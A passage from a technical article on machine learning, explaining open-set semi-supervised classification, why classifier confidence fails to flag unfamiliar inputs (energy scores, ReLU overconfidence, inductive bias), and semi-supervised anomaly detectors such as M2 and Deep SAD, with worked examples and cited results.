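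Sohn and colleagues also say that the strongly augmented copies are almost certainly outside the data distribution. FixMatch therefore trains the network to classify some out-of-distribution inputs confidently. That is the right behaviour under covariate shift, but it does not help a detector that relies on low confidence to find unusual images.

### A generator that fills the gaps

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts: a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial inputs, and a discriminator, which classifies inputs as real or artificial. In the semi-supervised version, the discriminator is a classifier with K known classes and an extra class, K + 1, for artificial inputs. It minimises the sum of three averages:

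- −ln P(y | x, y ≤ K) over labelled examples, the usual cross-entropy
- −ln P(y ≤ K | x) over unlabelled inputs, which should go to any of the known classes
- −ln P(K + 1 | x) over artificial inputs, which should go to the extra class

In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) prove that a perfectly realistic generator does not help the classifier. If artificial and real inputs have the same distribution, the best policy is to give the extra class a probability of ½ everywhere. A sufficiently flexible network can do that while dividing the other half among the known classes in any way that fits the labelled examples, including ways that misclassify other inputs. A useful generator instead produces inputs in the gaps between clusters.

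The argument for this uses the logits, which are w_k · z for the known classes and fixed at 0 for the extra class. After successful training, every known class's logit is negative at artificial points, and at least one is positive at real points. Suppose the classifier wrongly assigns an unlabelled cat to "dog". The dog logit is then positive at both this cat and any labelled dog. Since the logit is linear in the hidden features z, it must be positive everywhere on the line between them. But that line crosses the gap between the clusters, where artificial points have made the logit negative. The classifier therefore cannot make this mistake, provided that each cluster contains a labelled example and the artificial points cover the gaps.

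To produce such points, Dai and colleagues train the generator to minimise

−H(p_G) + E[ln p(x) · 1(p(x) > ε)] + ‖E_G[z] − E_U[z]‖²

where the averages E run over artificial inputs, except E_U, which runs over unlabelled ones. The first term favours variety. The second penalises artificial inputs whose density under the real data is above a threshold ε, and the third keeps their average features close to those of the real data.

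The second term requires an estimate of p(x), for which Dai and colleagues trained a separate density model. Adding the term reduced the average number of misclassified MNIST digits from 85 to 79.5, but made almost no difference on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, because the generator's images were already improbable there. The researchers didn't train a density model for CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 16.1% to 14.4% because they made the artificial images more varied.

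*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues that requiring the generator to fill all the space around the data is too strong. It instead requires only that some artificial point has features that are a linear combination of the features of two real points, at least one of which is labelled.

The extra class can serve as a "none of these" option for only some of the inputs an anomaly detector must reject. Dai and colleagues show that the region where all the known logits are negative must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The space outside the clusters is not convex, so the extra class cannot cover all of it. They therefore restrict the generator to a bounded region around the data, and their guarantee does not extend beyond that region. For instance, doubling a cat's feature vector doubles its positive cat logit and makes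 the extra class less likely.

A more direct problem is that the second average trains the classifier to put every unlabelled input in one of the known classes. If the unlabelled data contain airplanes, the classifier learns to label them as cats or dogs rather than as artificial.

### Unknown classes in the unlabelled data

Unknown classes can also affect how well a classifier separates the known ones. In the two-class example, suppose the unlabelled data include a third class, as common as each of the other two, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The density at 0, previously the lowest between the two centres, is now the highest. The sparsest points between the centres are at about −0.86 and +0.86. Moving the boundary to either point puts nearly all of the third class on one side and raises the error on the known classes from 2.3% to 6.5%. If the third class were centred at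 6 instead, the boundary could stay at 0. The classifier would remain accurate on the known classes but would assign the whole third class to the right-hand one.

Oliver and colleagues tested this on real images in 2018. Until then, researchers had usually made semi-supervised datasets by deleting some of the labels from a labelled dataset, which guarantees that the unlabelled images come from the known classes. Oliver and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic. Someone who wants to recognise ten people and has a few photographs of each might add a large collection of random faces, hardly any of which show those ten people.

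Their experiment used the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images per class. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the team varied how many of those four were animals. At 0% mismatch all four were animals, and at 100% they were airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The team compared several semi-supervised methods, including pseudo-labels and consistency regularisation, with a network trained only on the 2,400 labelled images.

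All the semi-supervised methods got worse when the labelled and unlabelled classes didn't match, and adding unlabelled images could make a network less accurate than using none. In the usual test with matching classes, the same methods had reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 20.3% to between 13.1% and 17.8%. Mismatch also leaves fewer relevant unlabelled images, but this alone could not raise the error above that of a network trained only on labelled images. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for each level of mismatch, and say that doing so might narrow the gap.

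Later results show that unlabelled data can improve accuracy even when they include unknown classes. *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also used the six animal classes, but with five labelled images per class and unlabelled images from all ten classes. A network trained on the labelled images alone was 26.8% accurate on the animals, while FixMatch, with no protection against the vehicles, reached 85.6%. This experiment had far fewer labels than the 2018 one, and its unlabelled data still included thousands of animals. Whether mixed data are worth using therefore depends on how much a classifier can learn from the labelled images alone and how many relevant images the unlabelled data contain.

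### Filtering and down-weighting

In open-set semi-supervised learning, the unlabelled data may contain unknown classes. Most methods try to identify inputs from these classes and reduce their influence. A common approach is to train a classifier on the labelled data and reject unlabelled inputs on which it is uncertain. Kong and colleagues point out that with few labels, the classifier is uncertain about nearly everything, so it also rejects many useful images.

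Their method, DAC, looks for disagreement instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained several networks with the same starting weights and labelled images but different samples of unlabelled images. The networks mostly agreed on images from known classes and disagreed much more on the others. DAC reproduces this within a single network by adding ten output layers, called heads, and training them to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled data. For each image it calculates a consensus score, the average over pairs of heads of

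exp(−‖p_i − p_j‖₁)

where ‖p_i − p_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' class probabilities. If two heads predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.8/0.2, the value is 0.82. If they predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, it is 0.20. DAC rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks a threshold that divides them into two groups. Images above the threshold count fully in the FixMatch loss, and images below it count less the lower their score. At half the threshold the weight is 0.35.

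The next table gives Kong and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 classes, with 50 known and 50 unknown. The figures are accuracies on test images from the known classes.

| Method | Handles unknown classes? | 5 labels per class | 10 labels per class | 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | – | 23.5% | 35.2% | 45.1% |
| FixMatch | No | 50.4% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
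| SimMatch | No | 54.2% | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| SSB | Yes | 42.4% | 53.9% | 67.9% |
| OpenMatch | Yes | 52.4% | 54.1% | 68.0% |
| IOMatch | Yes | 56.5% | 64.1% | 69.9% |
| DAC | Yes | 57.0% | 65.4% | 71.1% |

DAC has the highest accuracy in each column, but with ten labels per class, SimMatch comes within two points of it without any filter. Plain FixMatch beats five of the seven earlier open-set methods in that setting, two of which are in the table. Kong and colleagues report each method's best result over all training epochs, but a user would need a large labelled test set to pick that epoch.

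A comparison from October 2026 has a similar pattern. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, study unlabelled data that contain unknown classes and also have very uneven numbers of images per class. Their network computes a non-negative amount of evidence for each known class, and its uncertainty is

u = K / (K + total evidence)

With ten classes, the uncertainty u is 1 if there is no evidence and 0.1 if the evidence adds up to 90. In every training batch, the method treats the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty as possible members of unknown classes. It excludes them from pseudo-labelling and moves their features towards a central point, the hub, around which the known classes are spread out evenly.

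On CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class and 50 unknown classes, the method was 42.7% accurate. The best of its 13 competitors, FixMatch, was 3.25 points less accurate, although six of the others were designed for unknown classes. Only some of the gain came from the part of the method that handles unknown classes, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, that part added 2.6 points, while a term that gathers each class into a compact cluster added 10.5.

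### What a filter adds to the loss

A filter of this kind has the same labelled and unlabelled data as the loss it modifies, and none of the examples are marked as unknown. The filter adds a premise about how unknown inputs differ from known ones, such as that they produce little evidence or that differently trained heads disagree about them. The premise goes beyond the cluster assumption, and Kong and colleagues' preliminary experiment is evidence that the premise often holds for CIFAR-100.

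It will not always hold. If "dog" is a known class and the unlabelled data contain wolves, every head may confidently predict "dog", while an unusual breed of dog may make the heads disagree. The unlabelled data cannot always settle such cases, even in principle. Suppose all the labelled cats are ginger and the unlabelled data contain a separate cluster of black cats. This cluster looks just like a new class until someone labels one of its members.

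Yuan and colleagues prove that if the images their filter selects have little evidence and training gathers them near the hub, then the region around the hub also has little evidence. The proof starts from the images the filter selected, so it doesn't show that images from unknown classes are the ones with little evidence.

Better accuracy on the known classes is only indirect evidence that a filter recognises unknown ones, since down-weighting ambiguous images could help for other reasons. Kong and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which treats all the unknown classes as one extra class and averages the accuracy of each class. DAC scored 63.3% with 50 known classes and ten labels per class. The unknown group makes up only 1/51 of that average, so the score depends little on how many unknown images DAC identified as unknown.

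Some methods use outside information. Outlier exposure adds training examples that belong to no known class. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) uses a taxonomy, a tree of broader and narrower categories. Its system can give an unlabelled image a pseudo-label for a whole branch of the tree, so an unfamiliar species of bird may be labelled "bird" rather than as one of the known species. This works because a person has already specified how the known classes are related.

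### Semi-supervised learning on pretrained models

Developers now often start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset and adapt it to their task. Pretraining can replace part of what unlabelled data used to provide. Oliver and colleagues found in 2018 that a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images and then adapted with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method they tested. When they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes, the error rose to 12.9%. They got no convincing results when they transferred the same kind of model to images of house numbers, so the benefit seems to depend on how similar the two datasets are.

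Unlabelled data from the task itself can still help. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that vision models pretrained on millions of images benefit from semi-supervised learning but need a method designed for them. Its method combines the pseudo-labels of several pretrained models and adapts only a small number of parameters. Wallin and colleagues also found that their method, which uses mixed unlabelled data, outperformed self-supervised pretraining (pretraining without labels) followed by adaptation with labels. On iNaturalist19, a benchmark of species photographs, their method matched a fully supervised system with only 20 labelled images per class.

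With a pretrained model, the cluster assumption applies to the model's features rather than to pixels. If pretraining has grouped the images by class, a few labels are enough to name the groups, as in Castelli and Cover's analysis. But the same images can be grouped in more than one way. Grandvalet and Bengio tried to recognise seven facial expressions in a set of 375 photographs, which included several of each person. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar labelled image, had an error of 63%. They suggest that the most similar image often showed the same person with a different expression. Features that group photographs by person would work well for identifying people, but the cluster assumption would be false for recognising expressions.

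Pretraining may also help to separate unknown classes, because a general dataset can include many classes that the later task does not. However, adapting the model with ordinary pseudo-labels does not necessarily preserve that separation. In a task with only cats and dogs, if an image of an airplane passes the confidence threshold, the loss still trains the model to call it a cat or a dog.

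## Why training on class probabilities says nothing about unfamiliar inputs

Like a semi-supervised classifier, a classifier trained only on labelled examples does not learn which inputs are unfamiliar. Its training loss depends on the class probabilities p(y|x), which do not determine the input density p(x). This holds for any network or dataset, even when the classifier's class probabilities are exactly right.

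### What the cross-entropy loss constrains

The distribution of inputs and classes together is a product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x)

An ordinary classifier models only the first. If it outputs the probabilities q(y|x), its average cross-entropy loss over the training distribution is

L(q) = ∫ p(x) · [−Σ_y p(y|x) ln q(y|x)] dx

The part in square brackets is the expected loss at a single input, and it is lowest when q(y|x) equals p(y|x). For example, if 70% of the inputs at x belong to the first class, an output of 0.7 for that class gives an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for an output of 0.9 and 0.69 for an output of 0.5.

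In the expected loss, the density at x only weights the error there. The best output at x is the same whether the density is 0.2 or 0.002. Where the density is zero, every output gives the same expected loss.

The bell curves in the two-class example never reach zero, but a finite training set is still unlikely to include inputs far out in their tails. In a sample of a million inputs, the chance that any is greater than 9 is less than one in a million. There are almost certainly no training examples near x = 10, so the classifier's output there depends on the form of the classifier and how it was trained.

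As in Seeger's derivation, only an assumption could link the class probabilities to the distribution of inputs. The cluster assumption does not help here because data can be sparse even far from a decision boundary, so a confident prediction is not evidence that an input is common.

### No output for "none of these"

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

p(cat|x) = p(x|cat) / (p(x|cat) + p(x|dog))

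Now let x be a photograph of an airplane, with a density of 10⁻¹² among cats and 10⁻¹⁵ among dogs. It fits both classes badly, but dogs a thousand times worse, so the formula gives "cat" a probability of 99.9%. The division removes the information that both densities are tiny. Li and colleagues describe the same failure in terms of features, noting that an airplane may happen to have one that distinguishes cats from dogs while looking like neither.

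A two-class softmax comes closest to indicating "none of these" when it gives each class a probability of one half. But this is also the correct output for a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, or uncertainty about which known class is correct, from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A single set of class probabilities cannot express the two separately.

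Changing the output layer does not solve this by itself. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class allows all the outputs to be low at once. However, every training example belongs to a known class, so the loss is still lowest when each output equals p(y|x), and these probabilities sum to one wherever there are data. Adding an "unknown" class has a similar problem, because without examples of that class, the loss is lowest when its probability is zero for every training input.

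### A perfect classifier that is most certain far from the data

In the two-class example, the log-odds of the second class are

ln [p(2|x) / p(1|x)] = [(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x

so the second class has the probability 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). The next table compares this classifier's confidence with the density.

| x | Density p(x) | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
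| 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The classifier is least certain at x = 0, where inputs are fairly common, and most certain at x = 10, where there are practically none. Suppose a detector uses one minus the largest class probability as its anomaly score, with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. It rejects inputs between about −0.43 and 0.43 and accepts all others, including x = 10 and x = 1,000,000.

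How well this detector performs depends on where the anomalies are. If they form a new class centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUROC is 0.97. If the same class is centred at 10, the AUROC is practically zero, much worse than guessing.

These are the true class probabilities, so the cause is neither overfitting nor poor calibration (a mismatch between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right). Dividing all logits by a constant is a common correction for overconfidence, but with two classes it doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

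The rise in confidence depends on the shape of the curves. If each class instead follows a Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − μ)²) and falls much more slowly, the probability of the more likely class drops from 0.94 at x = 2 to 0.69 at x = 10. A perfect classifier can therefore become more or less certain away from the data, depending on how the class densities compare there. A developer with no data from that region cannot check which of these happens.

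Some detectors use epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the classifier's own parameters. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears with unlimited in-distribution training data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They fitted a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, estimated the uncertainty in its weights, and found that detection got worse as they added training data.

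The objection is strongest for simple models. A logistic classifier for the two-class example has only a slope and an intercept, so enough data will determine both, and with them the output at x = 10. More flexible networks can fit the same data and still give different outputs at x = 10. How much those outputs differ depends on which networks the developer trains, because the data do not determine it.

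### Discriminative and generative classifiers

A discriminative classifier models the class probabilities p(y|x) directly, while a generative classifier models the joint distribution p(x, y) and calculates the class probabilities from it. *GIM* (Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) explains that a generative classifier also gives p(x|y), which measures how well an input fits a class. Summing p(x, y) over the classes gives p(x).

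In the two-class example, a generative classifier would estimate the centre, spread and share of each bell curve. A discriminative classifier needs only the log-odds, 4x, which many different pairs of curves would produce. For instance, if the classes were centred at −8 and +8 with a standard deviation of 2, the log-odds would be 2 · 8 · x / 2², which is again 4x.

The perfect discriminative classifier is therefore the same in both cases, but x = 10 is far more unusual with the original curves. The density there is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the original curves and 0.06 with the wider ones, which put 10 only one standard deviation from the centre of the second class. No calculation based on the class probabilities can reveal which case applies, because both cases give the same probabilities at every x.

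Amit and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network trained on three groups of points in a plane. The network divided the whole plane among the three classes and was highly confident in large areas that contained no training data. When they added a fourth group, the network confidently assigned those points to one of the three classes.

Developers mostly use discriminative classifiers because they are more accurate in practice. The log-odds are also much simpler to estimate than the density of photographs. A generative classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs only as well as its density model allows.

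### The freedom to shift the logits

The logits, which a network computes before the probabilities, might still contain information about the density. With K classes there are K logits, but only K − 1 of the probabilities can vary freely because they sum to one, so the softmax discards one number per input.

Cross-entropy training does not determine that number. If the same amount c(x) is added to every logit,

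exp(ℓ_k + c(x)) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j + c(x)) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

because the factor exp(c(x)) cancels. The amount can be a different one for each input. The class probabilities, and therefore the loss, stay exactly the same.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed to use this freedom to represent the density. They interpret exp(ℓ_y) as proportional to p(x, y). The log-density of the input is then, up to a constant, the log-sum-exp of the logits:

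ln p(x) = ln Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) − ln Z

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the density integrate to one. Any classifier's logits can be read in this way, but adding c(x) to them also adds c(x) to the log-sum-exp. The next table gives the log-sum-exp for three sets of logits in the two-class example, all with log-odds of 4x.

| Logits of the two classes | x = −10 | x = 0 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
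| 0 and 4x | 0.0 | 0.7 | 40.0 |
| −2x and 2x | 20.0 | 0.7 | 20.0 |
| ln p(x, 1) and ln p(x, 2) | −33.6 | −2.9 | −33.6 |

The first set ranks x = 10 as the most normal of the three inputs and x = −10 as the least. The second ranks x = 0 as the least normal. Only the third gives the true log-density, and the cross-entropy loss does not favor it over the other two.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, nevertheless claim that the log-sum-exp of an ordinary classifier's logits, which is the negative of their energy score, is aligned with the input density. They point out that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Since the correct logit usually dominates the sum, training should raise the log-sum-exp on in-distribution data.

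A single training step often raises the log-sum-exp of the logits. If both logits are 0, a step of size 1 changes them to 0.5 and −0.5, and the log-sum-exp rises from 0.69 to 0.81. But a step can lower it on a badly misclassified example. If the logits are 0 and 4 and the first class is correct, a step of size 1 lowers it from 4.0 to 3.1.

Raising the log-sum-exp of the logits on the training data does not necessarily lower it elsewhere. In each training step, the changes to the logits sum to zero, so a classifier whose logits are linear in x and start at zero keeps a logit sum of zero. With enough data from the two-class example, its logits end up at −2x and 2x. Their log-sum-exp is about 4 at x = 2 and 20 at x = 10, so the energy score ranks x = 10 as the more normal input.

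The energy score beats the largest class probability on several benchmarks, so the logits of real networks can contain useful information, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will. *TriScore* (2026) also notes that some classes have higher logits than others for reasons unrelated to the individual input, and it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. This removes a constant offset for each class, but not a shift that varies with x. In the example, the average logits are already zero for the first two sets, so subtracting them changes nothing.

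Grathwohl and colleagues add a second term to the training loss so that the log-sum-exp represents a density. The term raises the log-sum-exp at training inputs and lowers it at inputs sampled from the model, which corrects a model that assigns high density to a region without training data. *AutoCLIP* (2023) states that interpreting the log-sum-exp as a density works best for classifiers trained with this kind of loss.

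The added term makes training less stable but lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the combined model was 92.9% accurate, compared with about 93.6% for a similar network trained only to classify.

### What ReLU networks do far from the data

The loss doesn't constrain what a network outputs far from its training data, but the network's structure can determine it. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks assign nearly all the probability to one class when an input is far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

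The theorem relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

ℓ(x) = Vx + a

The input space divides into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own a and its own matrix V, which has one row per class. The theorem states that if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every x, the largest class probability at αx approaches 1 as α grows.

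The proof has three steps:

1. The line from the origin through x eventually stays in one region. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many to pass through.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Since the rows differ, one class has the largest v_k · x, except in rare directions where two classes tie.
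3. The gap between that class's logit and every other logit then grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

A small network shows how hard it is to avoid this. Let the first logit be 0 and the second be

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 4)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, then falls back to 0 at x = 4 and remains 0 for all larger x. The network gives the second class a probability of 88% at x = 2 and 50% for every x above 4, which is what a developer would want far from the data. The theorem does not apply to this network because both logits have a slope of zero above 4, so the two rows of V are identical.

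But if training produces a final weight of 1.01 instead of 1, the second logit becomes 0.01x − 0.04 for x above 4. The probability is then 51.5% at x = 10, 72% at x = 100 and 99.995% at x = 1,000. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows in all its outer regions, and knew of no way to enforce this in training.

They also tested the result on image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN.

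Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because their pixel values exceed the maximum. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs. But when Hein and colleagues cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

Unbounded inputs are more realistic for measurements such as those in a patient's record, where a value may be in the wrong unit. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies what happens when one measurement grows and the others stay the same. If no entry of V is zero, the network's predictions converge to fixed values, and so do common measures of uncertainty, including the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. That disagreement may remain high, since two networks may each be certain of a different class. But it levels off as the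 measurement grows, so it cannot distinguish a somewhat unusual value from an impossible one.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian functions centred on the training points, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²). Far from all training points, every Gaussian is close to zero, so the logits are too, and Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities approach 1/K. This network can use the same cross-entropy loss, so the difference comes from its architecture.

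Adding layer normalisation is a smaller change that also affects how a network extrapolates. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so they do not grow without limit as the input gets larger. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded everywhere, if gradient descent trains the network to convergence on a squared-error loss. In the paper's experiments, the outputs of small networks with the layer also levelled off beyond the training data, while those of networks without it continued in a straight line.

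A bounded output can still be confident. If two logits can reach 5 and −5 but go no further, the larger probability can be 99.995%. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that minimising the training loss is not enough for their result. Networks with layer normalisation that reach the minimum can have arbitrarily large outputs away from the data. The guarantee depends on which of these networks gradient descent finds.

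### The case for inductive bias

A network and its training procedure tend to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This tendency, called inductive bias, may lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs even though the loss does not require it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) starts from the observation that confidence scores detect unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, well above chance.

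Their explanation uses the length of the hidden feature vector z and its angle to the weight vector of each class. A class's logit is

w_k · z = ‖w_k‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_k

Deep networks learn features that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images tend to have fewer of these features, which makes z shorter, or to have them in unusual combinations, which makes z point less directly towards any one class. Pearce and colleagues also find that trained networks spread their class weight vectors out fairly evenly. With perfectly even spacing and some further simplifications, the largest class probability is

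1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle to the nearest class. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points straight at a class gives 99.99%. Halving both the length and the cosine gives 70%.

One experiment tested the role of spacing by training small networks on three MNIST digits with the final-layer weights fixed in various arrangements. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate, but only those with evenly spaced or freely trained weights had a high AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing. The other arrangements also had a higher cross-entropy loss, so in this case training favours the arrangement that helps detection.

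*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the best constant prediction, the one a model would make if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. The features of unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input.

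These findings are compatible with the ReLU theorem because they concern different changes to the input. Multiplying an image by 100 magnifies its features, while rotating it or adding noise tends to weaken them. Pearce and colleagues argue that this makes low-dimensional examples misleading. On a line, the obvious way to create an outlier is to move far from the data, and a network has no complex features to extract.

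This is a fair criticism of the two-class example as a picture of how deep networks behave, but the conclusion about class probabilities still holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose every input has a second measurement that follows a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1 in both classes. The perfect classifier does not use this measurement, so an input with the values 2 and 50 gets the same 99.97% as one with the values 2 and 0, even though its second value is 50 standard deviations from the mean.

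The experiments show that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, and they suggest a plausible mechanism. But whether it will fall on a new kind of input depends on which features that input shares with the known classes, so the experiments cannot guarantee that it will. Pearce and colleagues tested unrelated datasets and warn that confidence may work less well elsewhere. Kang and colleagues mainly studied changes in the appearance of known classes. They found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network, and say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

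Predictions that move towards the class shares in the training set also do not always become uncertain. If 95% of the scans in the set are healthy, a network that falls back on those shares gives an unfamiliar scan a 95% probability of being healthy.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a loss whose best constant prediction is cautious. Their model predicts the reward for each possible answer instead of class probabilities. The reward is 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so a model that predicts the average rewards declines. In their tests, the model declined more often as the images became stranger, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined. The method still relies on unfamiliar inputs activating the features more weakly. If an airplane strongly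 activates the features for "cat", the model will predict a reward close to 1 for that answer.

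## Semi-supervised classifiers used as anomaly detectors

A developer who has found a few anomalies can label them and train a classifier with two classes, "normal" and "anomalous". The estimated probability of "anomalous" then serves as the anomaly score. Unlike a classifier for cats and dogs, this one has a class for inputs that do not belong. But it learns that class from the anomalies in its training data, and later anomalies may look nothing like them.

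### Anomalies need not resemble one another

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* objects to using semi-supervised classifiers as anomaly detectors because the cluster assumption holds for normal inputs but not for anomalies. Normal inputs tend to resemble one another, so a classifier can reasonably extend the label "normal" from one input to similar ones. Anomalies share only the fact that they are not normal. For example, a cracked screw and a screw of the wrong length are both anomalies, but labelled examples of cracks do not help a classifier recognise the wrong length. The paper concludes that a classifier learns to detect only anomalies similar to those in its training data.

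Anomaly detectors usually rely on the concentration assumption instead. Ruff and colleagues define it using the density of the normal data, p⁺(x). There must be a threshold τ for which the set

{x : p⁺(x) > τ}

is not empty but has a small volume. Everything outside the set is anomalous, and that region can be infinitely large. In the two-class example from the earlier sections, if both classes are normal, the intervals where the density exceeds 0.1 have a combined length of only 4.8 but contain 77% of the inputs.

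Some researchers also call this the cluster assumption, but it is a different claim because it does not involve class labels. The cluster assumption itself allows inputs of one class to lie in different clusters, so scattered anomalies do not contradict it. However, a label can spread only through a dense region, and no dense region connects a known anomaly to an unrelated one.

In the two-class example, suppose the curve around −2 describes normal inputs and the curve around +2 describes known anomalies. The best classifier gives "anomalous" a probability of almost 1 at x = 10 but practically zero at x = −10, even though −10 is eight standard deviations from the centre of the normal data. A detector that measured the distance from −2 would flag both points.

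*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of this problem. Suppose all the known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among normal patients but even rarer among the known anomalies, so a classifier that compares the two densities labels a patient with very low blood pressure as normal.

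### A generative model with a class variable

*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) introduced the semi-supervised classifier used in the 2019 experiment. The model, called M2, treats each input x as generated from a class y and a vector z that represents everything else about the input. For handwritten digits, y is the digit and z is the style of writing. When an input is unlabelled, y is a latent variable, so the model has to infer it.

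A neural network gives p(x|y, z), the probability of an input for a given class and style. Calculating p(x, y) exactly would require an average over every possible style, so training instead minimises an upper bound on −ln p(x, y):

L(x, y) = −E[ln p(x|y, z)] − ln p(y) + KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x, y) is another network's estimate of the style, and E averages over that estimate. The KL term measures how far the estimate is from p(z), the bell curve the model assumes for styles in general. The bound is low if the model can reproduce the input from its class and a plausible style.

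For an unlabelled input, a third network estimates the class probabilities, q(y|x), and the loss is

U(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) · L(x, y) − H(q(y|x))

where H is the entropy. Kingma and colleagues add a cross-entropy term so that q(y|x) also learns from the labelled examples. After training, q(y|x) is the classifier. With 100 labels on MNIST, M2 had an error of 12.0%, compared with 16.8% for a transductive SVM. A stacked version, M1+M2, which first learns features without labels, reduced the error to 3.3%.

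To turn this into an anomaly detector, the 2019 team let y take the values "normal" and "anomalous" and used q(anomalous|x) as the anomaly score. The q that minimizes the loss U depends only on the difference between the values of L for the two labels. If L is 100 for "normal" and 103 for "anomalous", U is lowest when q gives "normal" a probability of 95%. For a very strange image, L might be 500 and 503, and the best probability would still be 95%.

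U itself rises from about 100 to about 500. Since U is an upper bound on −ln p(x), the model does contain an estimate of how unusual the image is, but the class probability does not reflect it. The team's remark that such models have no notion of out-of-distribution inputs is therefore correct for the score they used, but not for U.

### Deep SVDD and Deep SAD

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a method from 2018, needs no labels. It trains a network φ to map the training inputs close to a fixed point c, called the centre, by minimising

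(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖²

plus a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of an input is its distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖.

Deep SVDD starts training from an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the input into a short vector and another reconstructs the input from that vector. It keeps the compressing network and sets c to that network's average output on the training data. The network could reach a loss of zero by mapping every input to c, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, Deep SVDD uses networks without bias terms or bounded activation functions.

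Deep SAD (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection), the method that the 2019 paper proposes, adds a term for m labelled examples:

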